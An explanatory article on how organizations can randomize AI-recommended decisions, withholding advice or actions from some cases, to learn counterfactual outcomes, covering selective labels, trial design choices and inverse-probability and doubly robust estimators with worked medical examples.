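# Randomizing AI-recommended decisions to learn what would have happened otherwise

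## Why following a recommendation hides whether it was right

AI systems now recommend actions to people in medicine, lending, criminal justice and many other fields, such as starting a drug, refusing a loan or releasing a defendant before trial. The advice is good only if the recommended action leads to a better outcome than the alternative would have. Judging it therefore requires a *counterfactual claim*, a statement about what would have happened under a choice that nobody made. People who follow the advice see only how the recommended action turned out, so they cannot check whether the advice helped.

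One remedy is to decide a share of the cases randomly. A hospital might randomly select one in ten eligible patients, treat them without the AI's recommendation, and compare their outcomes with those of the other patients. Each option available for random assignment is an *arm*. The cases that go without the AI's advice, or without the action it recommends, form the *withheld group*, which software companies call a holdout set. Drug trials use the same idea. The drawback is that if the advice is good, the people who go without it do worse.

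### Two possible outcomes, one of them visible

Statisticians reason about this problem using *potential outcomes*, the outcomes a case would have under each option. Jerzy Neyman applied this idea to agricultural field trials in 1923, and Donald Rubin popularized it in the 1970s (*An introduction to Causal Modelling*, 2025). A case has all its potential outcomes before anyone chooses. For example, a patient either would or would not recover with a drug, and either would or would not recover without it. The choice of treatment determines which of these two facts we observe.

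Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote the two outcomes of a unit *u* as Y_t(u) under the treatment and Y_c(u) under the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference, Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, so the effect can't be observed either. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Van Buuren, in *Problem of causal inference*, describes a patient, Joyce, who lives four more years on the standard treatment. She would have died after one year with a new kind of surgery, but her doctors cannot find that out.

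People sometimes feel sure of both outcomes. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on is confident that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That confidence depends on assuming that the lamp behaves the same way from one minute to the next, and Holland points out that the person would be less sure if the lamp had been flickering all evening. The assumption is reasonable for many machines, but not for a patient with a serious infection, whose condition changes by the hour and in response to the first treatment.

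Suppose an AI reviews 1,000 patients and recommends a drug for 500 of them. All 500 take it and 350 recover, a rate of 70%. The other 500 go without the drug, and 300 of them recover. The AI estimates that only 50% of the treated patients would have recovered without the drug, which would mean the drug raised their recovery rate by 20 percentage points. At least two different situations could produce these figures.

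| | What the records hold | World where the AI is right | World where the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended 500, with the drug | 350 recover | 350 recover | 350 recover |
| The same 500, without the drug | nothing | 250 would recover | 375 would recover |
| Other 500, without the drug | 300 recover | 300 recover | 300 recover |
| Effect on the recommended 500 | unknown | +20 points | −5 points |

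The hospital's files would be identical in both worlds, patient for patient. It is tempting to compare the two groups directly, 70% against 60%, and to credit the drug with 10 points. That answer is wrong in both worlds, because the gap between the groups mixes the effect of the drug with a difference between the patients:

observed gap = effect on those who took the drug + (their recovery rate without it − the other group's recovery rate without it)

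If the AI is right, the drug went to sicker patients, and the raw gap is 20 + (50 − 60) = 10. If the AI is wrong, the drug went to patients who would have done well anyway, and the raw gap is −5 + (75 − 60) = 10. Holland, who derives a version of this equation, calls the raw gap the "prima facie" causal effect.

Nor does it help if the AI has a fine record of prediction. It might have forecast a 70% recovery rate on the drug to the decimal point, and that accuracy would concern only the visible half of the comparison. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that measures of accuracy give little assurance that predictions will improve outcomes, and that evaluators should ask what happens with the system and without it. (A correct warning can even look like an error afterwards, if staff act on it and avert the danger.)

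### Why more records of the same kind do not help

The records also allow more extreme worlds than the two in the table. If none of the 500 patients would have recovered without the drug, it raised the recovery rate by 70 percentage points. If all of them would have, it lowered the rate by 30. That range is 100 points wide, and five million records would leave a range just as wide. A larger sample makes the 70% figure more precise, but each additional patient who takes the drug adds one visible outcome and one missing outcome, as *From controlled to undisciplined data* (2020) observes of such data in general.

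*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its current name. Data are *selectively labelled* when earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed. In bail decisions, for example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), D’Amour describes meeting the same problem as a graduate student consulting for a company that made very small loans. The company could check the AI where it was stricter than the loan officers, because those loans had been made and the borrowers had repaid or defaulted. But when the AI would have lent to an applicant whom an officer had refused, there was no loan to check, and any number of these applicants, from none to all, might have defaulted. D’Amour simplifies a result that Ben-Michael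 and colleagues proved in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) to show that the range of possible conclusions about the AI’s performance widens in proportion to the share of applicants in this group.

*Counterfactual predictions under runtime confounding* (Coston, 2021) sets out conditions under which ordinary records can sometimes stand in for the missing outcomes. The decision in one case must not affect the outcome of another, every case must have had some chance of receiving the decision in question, and the records must cover every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A hospital that always follows its AI fails the second condition, because every patient for whom the AI recommends a drug receives it, leaving no similar untreated patients for comparison. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and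 Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail on selective labels even when the records include every relevant factor.

Doctors who sometimes overrule the AI supply some comparison cases, but they choose those cases for their own reasons. Suppose they skip the drug for 40 patients who already look better, and 36 of them recover. That 90% recovery rate describes patients who were already improving, and the records may not show what the doctors noticed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines cases where the decision-maker saw more than the records contain. For the measures it studies, the data then support only a range of answers. A single answer requires further assumptions, chiefly that the recorded facts account for which outcomes are visible.

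A large study of septic shock, a collapse of blood pressure caused by infection, shows how much can depend on such assumptions. Doctors treat septic shock first with norepinephrine and may add a second drug, vasopressin, but they disagree about when. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 3,608 patients to train a reinforcement learning model, a program that searches for the decision rule with the highest expected reward, and then compared its rule with what clinicians had done for 10,217 patients elsewhere. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, while the clinicians had started it in 31%. Where care matched the rule, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

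The team adjusted for a long list of measurements, but the model had no data on the source of the infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control. The team calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it raised both the likelihood of rule-matching care and the risk of death by a little over 45%. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, conclude that fairly small unrecorded differences could influence the result. They also find the benefit larger than earlier research would suggest. Pooled randomized trials of vasopressin-type drugs put the relative risk of death at 0.95, with an interval (0.87 to 1.04) that includes no effect. Those trials tested whether to give the drug more than when to start it, so the comparison is loose, but it is still a reason for caution. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomized trials before anyone uses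 the rule at the bedside. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* presented the association as cause and effect in its headline, although the critical care specialist it quoted warned that the study does not show the model to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

### What random assignment adds

The hospital could randomly choose 100 of the 500 patients for whom the AI recommends the drug and withhold it from them. Because the choice is random, sicker patients would be no more likely than healthier ones to be in the withheld group, and the same holds for every trait that no one recorded or thought of. The two groups would therefore be alike on average, so the outcomes of the 100 would show roughly what would have happened to the other 400 without the drug.

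Holland explains this using averages. The mean outcome of those who took the drug is E(Y_t | S = t), where S is the treatment a patient received. Normally, this mean describes only the patients who took the drug. Randomization makes S independent of both potential outcomes, so this mean equals E(Y_t), the mean if everyone in the population had taken the drug. The same goes for the patients who went without. The difference between the two observed means then estimates E(Y_t − Y_c), the *average effect*. If some patients are more likely than others to get the drug, the analyst must weight the outcomes using each patient's known *assignment probability*.

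In the world where the AI is right, about 50 of the 100 patients not given the drug recover; in the other world, about 75 do. Both numbers vary by chance, so at the usual 95% confidence, the hospital would estimate a benefit of 20 points give or take 11 in the first world, and a harm of 5 points give or take 10 in the second. The second result is enough to refute the AI's claim of a 20-point benefit, but it doesn't establish that the drug does harm, because an effect of zero lies well within the margin. Settling that would take a much larger group of patients not given the drug.

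Trials can also randomize whole hospitals. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital was randomly assigned to begin with one of two policies, starting vasopressin when the other drugs reached a low dose or when they reached four times that dose, and then switched policy every month. With the expected enrollment of about 2,050 patients, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths within 28 days from 33.0% to 27.6%. Because it compares two fixed thresholds, it can show whether earlier vasopressin saves lives in these hospitals, but the reinforcement learning rule, which weighs many measurements at once, would still need its own trial.

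Ben-Michael and colleagues propose randomizing whether a human decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation, rather than randomizing the treatment itself. This design can be used even where the law reserves the decision for a person. But randomization does not prevent the assignment of one case from affecting the decision in the next. Raji and Liu argue that this happens because a judge who sees the advice in only some cases may heed it less than one who sees it in all of them.

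Randomization also cannot show what would have happened to any one person under the other choice. Suppose the AI is right, and a trial is so large that its recovery rates, 70% with the drug and 50% without it, are exact. The drug may have rescued 20% of patients and harmed nobody, or it may have rescued 50% and harmed 30%, who would have recovered only without it. Both mixtures, and everything in between, produce the same average effect of 20 points. For a patient who took the drug and recovered, the probability that the drug made the difference could be anywhere from about 29% to about 71%. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* describes this limit as logical and not merely statistical. Holland warns that when effects vary a great deal, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to a particular person.

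To get evidence closer to the individual, the hospital can estimate the drug's effect in smaller groups, such as patients over 70 or those with failing kidneys, though each estimate is still an average. This lets it check a claim such as "half of the patients like these would have recovered without the drug", but not "this patient would have died without it". If an AI makes claims of the second kind case by case, the hospital can check them only across many cases together.

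### What the evidence costs

The hospital in the example withheld the drug from 100 of 500 eligible patients, so its *exploration rate*, the share of eligible decisions randomly assigned to the withheld group, was 20%. If the AI's estimate is right, about 20 people fail to recover who would have recovered on the drug. In the case where the AI is wrong, the withheld group has 5 more recoveries than it would have had on the drug. The loss from a lottery is greatest when the advice is good, and nobody knows beforehand how good it is. An organization's *exploration budget* is the total loss, in money or in harm, that it expects and accepts in exchange for the evidence.

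The budget makes possible an *oversight signal*, which is evidence that an overseer, such as a hospital board or a regulator, can use to tell a right counterfactual claim from a wrong one. The signal's quality depends on precision and freedom from bias, and it can have either without the other. The septic shock study gives a fairly precise figure with a bias of unknown size. A lottery that withheld the drug from only 10 patients would be unbiased and would lead to about 2 fewer recoveries at most, but its margin of error would be about 30 percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish a recovery rate of 50% from one of 75%.

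Whether the evidence is worth the harm and expense of getting it depends largely on how many decisions it will inform. If 10,000 more patients are due to receive the drug and the AI is wrong by as much as in the example, following its advice will mean 500 fewer recoveries, and risking 20 recoveries to find that out seems modest. If only 50 more patients will ever face the choice, the same error would mean two or three fewer recoveries, and randomizing could easily do more harm than the error.

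## Choosing the claim to test and the thing to randomize

The statement "the AI helped" can mean four things, and testing each one requires randomizing something different. An organization has to randomize the action to test whether the recommended action was better than the alternative, the display of the advice to test whether showing it to people improved outcomes, and the choice of model to test whether this model advised better than another. To test whether using the system at all was worthwhile, it has to randomize which cases the AI scores.

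### Four claims about one drug

Suppose an AI recommends a drug for a group of patients, and the drug raises their recovery rate from 50% to 55%. Doctors who see the recommendation always follow it, and doctors who don't see it give the drug to 30% of these patients anyway. An older model would have recommended the drug for 80% of them, and doctors would have followed that advice too. Finally, scoring a patient means collecting extra data, and the delay lowers the recovery rate of scored patients by one point. Four trials, each large enough to remove chance error, would give these results:

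| What chance decides | Claim it tests | Recovery in the two arms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient gets the drug | The drug helps these patients | 55% and 50% | 5 points |
| Whether the doctor sees the advice | Showing the advice helps | 55% and 51.5% | 3.5 points |
| Which model gives the advice | The new model advises better than the old one | 55% and 54% | 1 point |
| Whether the AI scores the patient | Having the system helps | 55% and 52.5% | 2.5 points |

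The 3.5 points are the drug's effect multiplied by the share of patients whose treatment the advice changes, 5 × (1 − 0.30). This assumes that the drug helps those patients, on average, as much as it helps the whole group. But doctors may well pick out the patients who benefit most. If the 30% whom doctors would have treated anyway gained 12 points from the drug, the other 70% would gain only 2, and withholding the advice would show an effect of 1.4 points.

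The calculation also assumes that advice affects patients only by changing who gets the drug. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that even a weak predictor might improve outcomes by increasing oversight or making decisions more consistent. So a benefit from showing advice does not prove that the recommended action works.

A null result for the advice also doesn't refute the claim about the action. If doctors would have given the drug to 95% of these patients without the advice, showing it would add a quarter of a point, which few trials could detect. Brand, Sachs and colleagues (2023) describe the same possibility for biomarkers, measurements that predict which treatment suits a patient, in *Confirmatory prediction-driven RCTs in comparative effectiveness settings for cancer treatment*. A biomarker can predict well and still be useless if physicians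 can already sort the patients using routine information.

A trial of advice can also help estimate the effect of the action if it records what people decided. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) divides the effect of the advice by the share of decisions it changed. Here, 3.5 / 0.70 recovers the drug's 5-point effect on the patients whose treatment changed. The method assumes that advice never pushes a doctor away from the recommended action, and it doesn't measure the drug's effect on patients who would have received it anyway.

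Comparing two models shows a small effect because they agree on most patients. *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* describes this dilution in trials that compare treatment strategies, which it says need large samples and do not compare the treatments directly. A hospital that runs both models in the background can randomize only the patients on whom they disagree. In the example, these are one patient in five, and the difference among them is the full 5 points.

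Only the trial of scoring measures the burden of collecting the data, since the other three score every patient in both arms. That burden can be considerable. For example, the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that many US cities have used to rank homeless people for housing, takes about an hour and includes sensitive questions. But if a hospital leaves some patients unscored, it may not know which of them the AI would have picked, so it has to compare all patients. If the AI recommends the drug for half of them and changes nothing for the rest, the average benefit shrinks to 0.75 points (half of 3.5, minus one point for the delay).

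### Risk, benefit and the reuse of a trial

Many AI systems predict a risk and leave the action to someone else. In potential-outcomes notation, such a system estimates E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without the action for people with recorded traits X. The benefit of acting is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], and the people at highest risk may not benefit most. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* therefore contrasts choosing people by predicted risk with choosing them by how much the action would help. It also separates the effect of scores on decisions from the effect of decisions on outcomes.

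One trial can test both the accuracy of risk predictions and the benefit of acting on them. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial that randomly divided people into a group eligible for extra outreach and one that received only existing services. The team then chose eligible people for outreach from several tiers of predicted risk, not only the highest. Outcomes in the existing-services group show whether the predictions were accurate, and the difference between the groups within each tier shows whom outreach helps.

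Randomizing the action also produces records that can be used to evaluate models built later. Li and Imai (2024), in *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning*, consider a rule f that recommends treatment or no treatment from a patient's traits X. The value of the rule is E[Y(f(X))], the mean outcome if everyone received what it recommends. An analyst can estimate this value for any such rule from an existing trial, using the patients whose randomly assigned treatment matched the rule's recommendation. The trial must have included the kinds of patients whom the new rule would treat differently, so a lottery limited to one model's recommendations is less reusable.

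Li and Imai also compare this approach with a new trial that assigns some patients to the rule itself. They measure how much better the rule does than treating the same share of patients at random. They prove that the existing trial gives the more precise estimate when the arms are equal in size and some other simplifying assumptions hold, but caution that other allocations could reverse the result.

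### Cases, decision-makers, sites and periods

The next choice is the unit of randomization. Randomizing individual cases gives the most units and so, other things being equal, the smallest margin of error. Larger units reduce precision because the cases within them resemble one another. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the *intracluster correlation*, which runs from 0 to 1. To estimate how many independent cases a sample is equivalent to, they usually divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × the correlation, where m is the number of cases per unit. With a correlation of 0.05, 1,000 patients spread over 20 doctors provide about as much information as 290 independent patients, and 1,000 spread over five hospitals provide about as much as 91. Kim, Schauer and Ciolino (2025), in *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research*, add that trials of whole groups are harder to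 blind and more likely to begin with dissimilar arms.

Researchers accept these drawbacks when people cannot keep the trial arms separate. In a Danish trial of video streaming in emergency calls, described by Kim and colleagues, the designers randomized groups of dispatchers because switching between audio and video from call to call seemed too difficult. *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System* reports a trial that randomized 19 British general practices because every clinician in a practice could open the tool once it was installed. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Kenyan trial of a language model randomized clinicians for a similar reason.

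Researchers also need to define a "case" when the same people can come back. One earlier trial in child protection randomized by day and team, so families reported again got a new draw and were more likely to end up in the advised arm at least once. *Better Together* (2025) describes a later trial that randomized each household once and kept it in the same arm.

Cases also affect one another when they compete for something scarce. If advice sends one patient to the last intensive care bed, a patient whose doctors were not shown the advice may lose it. A case-by-case comparison then counts both the first patient's gain and the second patient's loss as a benefit of the advice, although the hospital's patients overall have gained little. Randomizing whole hospitals avoids this error as long as they do not share beds.

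Randomizing time periods yields many units from a few sites. One trial that Kim and colleagues list divided the calendar at each of seven emergency departments into 30 one-week blocks, for a total of 210 units. The weakness is that effects can carry over from one period to the next. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for evaluating AI in heart imaging, warns that what clinicians learn while using an AI may stay with them after they switch to the other arm.

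Algorithms can also carry effects over. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied reminders to sleep on a short-video platform. The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use but increased it by 14.75%, and its effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommendation algorithm had learned from the viewing data the campaign generated. An organization can prevent this by freezing its model during the trial or by training a separate copy on each arm's data.

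### How the mix of cases changes the decision-maker

Raji and Liu argue that a judge may heed advice less when it appears in only some cases, and they use a model to show how large the resulting error could be. Suppose that in 30% of all cases an AI recommends detention when the judge would otherwise release the defendant, and that it never recommends release when the judge would otherwise detain. The judge's chance of following the advice to detain is 20% plus 60% times the share of past cases that came with advice. A judge who always sees advice follows it 80% of the time, which raises the detention rate by 24 points. In a trial that shows advice in a random half of cases, the judge follows it only 50% of the time, so the measured effect is 15 points.

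The error can also go the other way. If judges tire of "high risk" warnings, a trial that shows only half of them will overstate the effect of showing them all. Raji and Liu applied their models to data from a pretrial trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The estimated effect changed up to tenfold for non-white women, and hardly at all for white men, depending on how they spread the advised cases over simulated judges. They have not tested the models on real judges. They also show why a standard check could miss the problem. The Dane County researchers had found no significant spillover between cases, but their test reshuffled the order of advised cases while keeping their share constant, and in Raji and Liu's models the spillover depends on that share.

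Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026, and found that only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or persisted after the advice stopped. Of the 274 trials, 189 randomized decision-makers, 52 randomized individual decisions and 11 randomized clusters of decision-makers. Another 21 compared decisions before and after advice without randomizing, and one did not specify its method. These counts are approximate because an AI tool screened the papers and one person checked the data it extracted, correcting the unit of randomization in 64 entries.

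They propose measuring four effects at a given time. In the example below, doctors who have never had advice make the right decision in 70% of cases in month six. The figure is 78% for doctors who first receive advice that month, 74% for those who have had it all along, and 66% for those who had it until that month.

| Effect | Comparison in month six | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Advice all along, against never | 74 − 70 = +4 |
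| Immediate | Advice for the first time, against never | 78 − 70 = +8 |
| Habituation | Advice all along, against the first time | 74 − 78 = −4 |
| Skilling | Advice just removed, against never | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, and it measures what a hospital would gain by giving everyone the advice. The hospital can use the other effects to decide what to fix. If an immediate harm fades with use, doctors need training before they use the tool on patients. A benefit that fades could mean that doctors have begun to accept all the advice or ignore all of it, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. The skilling effect is negative if doctors have come to rely on the advice and now decide worse without it, and positive if they have learned from it.

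Now suppose the hospital randomizes case by case, with advice in half of the cases, and that habits change in proportion to exposure. Doctors would be right in 76% of advised cases and 68% of unadvised ones. The trial would report a benefit of 8 points, twice the global effect, partly because the withheld group no longer shows how doctors decide when they have never had the AI. In general, if a share p of cases comes with advice, such a trial measures

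immediate effect + p × habituation effect − p × skilling effect

Withholding advice from only a small group brings p close to 1, which captures nearly all of the habituation, but it also means the skilling effect can distort the unadvised decisions more. Lowering the exploration rate therefore does not reliably remove the bias.

Wang and Baiocchi calculate the bias for three simple models without any skilling effect. When decision-makers gradually defer more to a fairly accurate algorithm, case-by-case randomization understates the global effect. For example, if the algorithm is right 80% of the time, a first exposure raises agreement with it by 10 points and long exposure adds 20 more, correct decisions rise by 18 points in the long run, but a trial with advice in half of the cases shows a gain of 12. Case-by-case randomization also understates the effect when people learn to tell good advice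 from bad, but overstates it when they lose trust after seeing mistakes.

Their remedy is a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomly assigns some decision-makers to have advice throughout, some never to have it, and the rest to start or stop having it at randomly assigned times. At each point the analyst can compare decision-makers across the four histories in the table. The design requires at least two decision-makers for every time period, and Wang and Baiocchi derive group sizes that minimize the worst-case error.

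The drawback of the new design is lower precision. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing deference, it needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect with less total error than case-by-case randomization when exposure had a strong influence, and about 3,700 when the influence was weak. The median trial in their review had 89. A hospital with few doctors that mainly wants the global effect would do better to assign each doctor permanently to advice or no advice, which Wang and Baiocchi recommend considering when decision-makers are scarce. Case-by-case randomization is still reasonable when there is good reason to expect little learning or reliance, but it cannot separate the four effects without further assumptions.

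For hospitals, they suggest storing each clinician's schedule in the record system, so that the software shows advice only when scheduled. If clinicians influence one another's opinion of the tool or compete for beds, whole sites, rather than individual clinicians, may have to follow the schedules. The framework assumes a fixed algorithm that recommends one of a set of actions. It doesn't cover language models that write free text and adapt to their users, or effects in the very long run.

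### Defining the comparison and the outcome in advance

Before randomization starts, the organization should write down what each arm will do, which outcome it will compare, and whether it wants the effect of being assigned to an arm or of actually following it. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) recommends this precision and warns against strategies that no one would use, such as taking a treatment continuously without ever receiving a rescue medication. In a trial that withholds a drug from one group, doctors will still give it to some patients in that group who get worse, so a realistic comparison arm is "no drug unless the patient deteriorates in a specified way".

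The comparison arm can determine whether an AI looks useful. Suppose half of all patients do best on drug A and half on drug B, with a 60% recovery rate on the right drug and 50% on the wrong one. A perfect model would achieve 60% recovery, compared with 55% for random choice and 59% for doctors who choose correctly nine times in ten. The model's benefit is 5 points over chance but 1 point over doctors. Brand and colleagues argue that when both treatments are already approved, the relevant comparison is the doctor's own choice. They note that a trial that only randomizes treatments cannot provide this comparison, because random assignment does not reproduce how doctors choose. Researchers could instead record each doctor's intended choice before randomization and evaluate it as another rule, although doctors may choose less carefully when the choice has no consequences.

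The outcome should be close to what the organization cares about. One widely used healthcare algorithm seemed fair when evaluators measured patients' needs by their medical costs, but direct measures of health showed large racial disparities. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients. Evaluators must also measure the outcome the same way in both arms. If advice leads doctors to order more tests, they will make more diagnoses in the advised arm even when its patients are no sicker.

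Some outcomes are too rare or too slow for a short trial. The Kenyan trial measured treatment failure within 14 days. Simulations based on its initial results indicated that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, could take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. The Dane County trial followed defendants for two years. When an outcome takes years, the organization can choose an early measure for interim decisions and a later one for the final decision, and keep the assignment records until the later results arrive. It should also decide how long the withheld group will go without advice, because giving everyone the AI after six months would make a five-year comparison much less informative.

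If following everyone is too expensive, following a random subset may be enough. *Adaptive Sampling of Costly Outcomes in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a trial of 1,000 people with a budget for about 400 measurements. The trial might give people whose outcomes are hard to predict an 80% chance of being measured, and people whose outcomes are predictable a 20% chance. The statistician sets these probabilities without knowing which arm each person is in, and the analysis uses the recorded probabilities to correct for the uneven sampling.

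An organization may replace the model it is testing before a slow outcome can be measured. A trial of the old model's advice then evaluates a system no longer in use. A trial that randomized the action remains more useful because analysts can evaluate the new model with its records, as long as the patients and the treatment have not changed much.

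## Running the lottery and estimating from its records

Once an organization has defined the arms and the outcome, it can start assigning cases. The order of the steps matters because an analyst can correct for unequal assignment probabilities, but not for choices people made after learning which arm a case was in.

### Eligibility, claim, draw and log

The hospital first decides which cases can enter the lottery, using only facts available before the draw. A doctor who believes a patient must have the drug can exclude that patient, but only at this stage. If doctors could exclude patients after the draw, they would mostly remove those assigned to the arm the doctors disliked, and the groups would no longer be alike. Excluded patients have no chance of entering the withheld group, so the results do not apply to patients like them.

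The AI then predicts the outcome of every eligible case under each arm, such as a 70% chance of recovery with the drug and 50% without it. The hospital timestamps these predictions and stores them where neither the AI nor its developer can change them. The hospital needs predictions for the withheld cases too, because it will later compare advised and withheld cases with similar predicted benefits.

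The software draws the arm only after that, and neither the AI nor the doctor should be able to influence or predict the result. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that randomizes choices such as which news story to show and learns from the results. It does all its randomization in one place and seeds its random number generator with the identifiers of the case and the application, so an auditor can repeat any draw. A hospital would have to add a secret number to the seed, or anyone who knew the method could work out a patient's arm in advance.

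For each decision, the Decision Service logs the context, the action it chose, the probability of that action and, later, the outcome. When people make the final decision, the log should also hold the available options, the arm drawn and the action taken. Everything except the action taken and the outcome has to go into the log at the moment of the draw, before other software can overwrite it. To test the effect of logging errors, Agarwal and colleagues took a day of records from the MSN news site, introduced errors they had seen in practice, and trained a decision rule on the result. With correct records, the rule's estimated performance was within 5% of its performance on separate test data. When the context mistakenly included the chosen action, the two differed by a factor of 8.7.

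Finally, the analyst compares cases by the arm the lottery assigned them to, regardless of what happened afterwards. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) notes that this comparison stays valid even when it includes people who never received what they were assigned.

### Weighting each outcome by its probability

A hospital may not want to use the same exploration rate everywhere. Suppose it withholds the AI's advice in half of 1,000 low-stakes cases but in only a tenth of 1,000 high-stakes cases, with these results:

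| | Advice shown | Advice withheld | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 450 of 500 succeed (90%) | 440 of 500 succeed (88%) | +2 points |
| High stakes | 540 of 900 succeed (60%) | 50 of 100 succeed (50%) | +10 points |
| All cases, raw | 990 of 1,400 (70.7%) | 490 of 600 (81.7%) | −11 points |
| All cases, weighted | 75% | 69% | +6 points |

The advice helps in both kinds of case, but the raw totals make it look harmful because low-stakes cases, which usually succeed, make up 83% of the withheld group and only 36% of the advised group.

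The *inverse-probability estimator* corrects this by dividing each outcome by the probability of the arm that the case drew. For n cases, where case i drew arm Aᵢ, had outcome Yᵢ and had probability pᵢ(a) of drawing arm a, the estimated mean outcome under arm a is

(1/n) × Σ 1[Aᵢ = a] × Yᵢ / pᵢ(a)

The term 1[Aᵢ = a] equals 1 if the case drew arm a and 0 otherwise. In the example, a success in the withheld group counts as 2 if the case was low-stakes (1/0.5) and as 10 if it was high-stakes (1/0.1). The estimate without advice is (440 × 2 + 50 × 10) / 2,000, or 69%. With advice it is (450/0.5 + 540/0.9) / 2,000, or 75%.

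To see why the estimator is unbiased, take one high-stakes case that would succeed without advice. It has a 10% chance of entering the withheld group and counting as 10, and a 90% chance of counting as 0, so its expected contribution is exactly 1. This works for any probability above zero, as long as the log holds the one in force when the case was drawn. (Some lotteries change their probabilities as results arrive.)

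The drawback is variance. A case that would succeed contributes 1/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its contribution has a variance of (1 − p)/p, which is 1 when p is 50%, 9 when it is 10% and 99 when it is 1%. The rarest assignments therefore dominate the error. In the example, the 6-point gain has a 95% margin of about 5.5 points either way, and the 100 high-stakes cases in the withheld group account for nearly four-fifths of the variance. Agarwal and colleagues give a general bound on the error that shrinks as 1/√(εN), where N is the number of cases and ε is the smallest probability of any action, so halving ε requires twice as many cases for the same guarantee.

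That margin assumes that the hospital fixed the group sizes in advance. If the software runs the lottery separately for each case, 110 high-stakes cases might end up in the withheld group instead of 100. With the same 50% success rate, the formula would then estimate high-stakes success at 55%, only because the group was larger. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n brings the estimate back to 50%, but introduces a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

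Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) needed weights of this kind in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* for a trial of reminders to renew student financial aid. In 2018, 10% of the 30,627 students in an early batch received no reminders, compared with 25% of the 10,011 students in a later batch.

### Adding a model of the outcome

Another way to reduce the variance is to predict outcomes from the recorded traits of each case and use the lottery to correct the predictions. This is the *doubly robust* estimator. If m(Xᵢ, a) is the predicted outcome of a case with traits Xᵢ under arm a, the estimated mean is

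(1/n) × Σ { m(Xᵢ, a) + 1[Aᵢ = a] × (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ, a)) / pᵢ(a) }

Suppose the model predicts 55% success for every high-stakes case without advice, when the true figure is 50%. The 100 withheld cases have 50 successes, 5 fewer than predicted. Weighted by 10, that shortfall becomes 50 successes among 1,000 cases, or 5 percentage points, and subtracting it from the prediction gives an estimate of 50%. A poor model makes the estimate less precise, but doesn't bias it if the lottery probabilities are right and the model was fitted to cases other than the ones it predicts. Analysts usually meet the second condition by splitting the data into parts and predicting each part with a model fitted to the rest.

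*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) shows why the doubly robust estimator is more precise. The variance of the plain estimator includes a term equal to (1 − p)/p times the square of the expected outcome. The doubly robust estimator replaces the expected outcome in that term with the model's error. For the withheld high-stakes cases, this reduces the term from 9 × 0.50² = 2.25 to 9 × 0.05² ≈ 0.02. With independent draws, the standard error of their success rate falls from 6.9 points to 5.0.

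Dividing by the sum of the weights would have worked about as well here, because this model makes the same prediction for everyone. A model that can tell cases apart helps more. If it could correctly sort the high-stakes cases into a half with an 80% chance of success and a half with a 20% chance, the standard error would be 4.1 points. The remaining error comes from chance variation in the outcomes themselves, which no model can remove.

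The estimator's second advantage, which gives it the name "doubly robust", is that it is unbiased if either the probabilities or the outcome model is correct. When both are somewhat wrong, the bias is the product of the two errors. Suppose the log gives a 10% chance of withholding advice, but a software fault made it 8%. If the true success rate without advice is 50%, the plain estimator would put it at 40%. The doubly robust estimator, with a model that is off by 5 points, would be wrong by 1 point.

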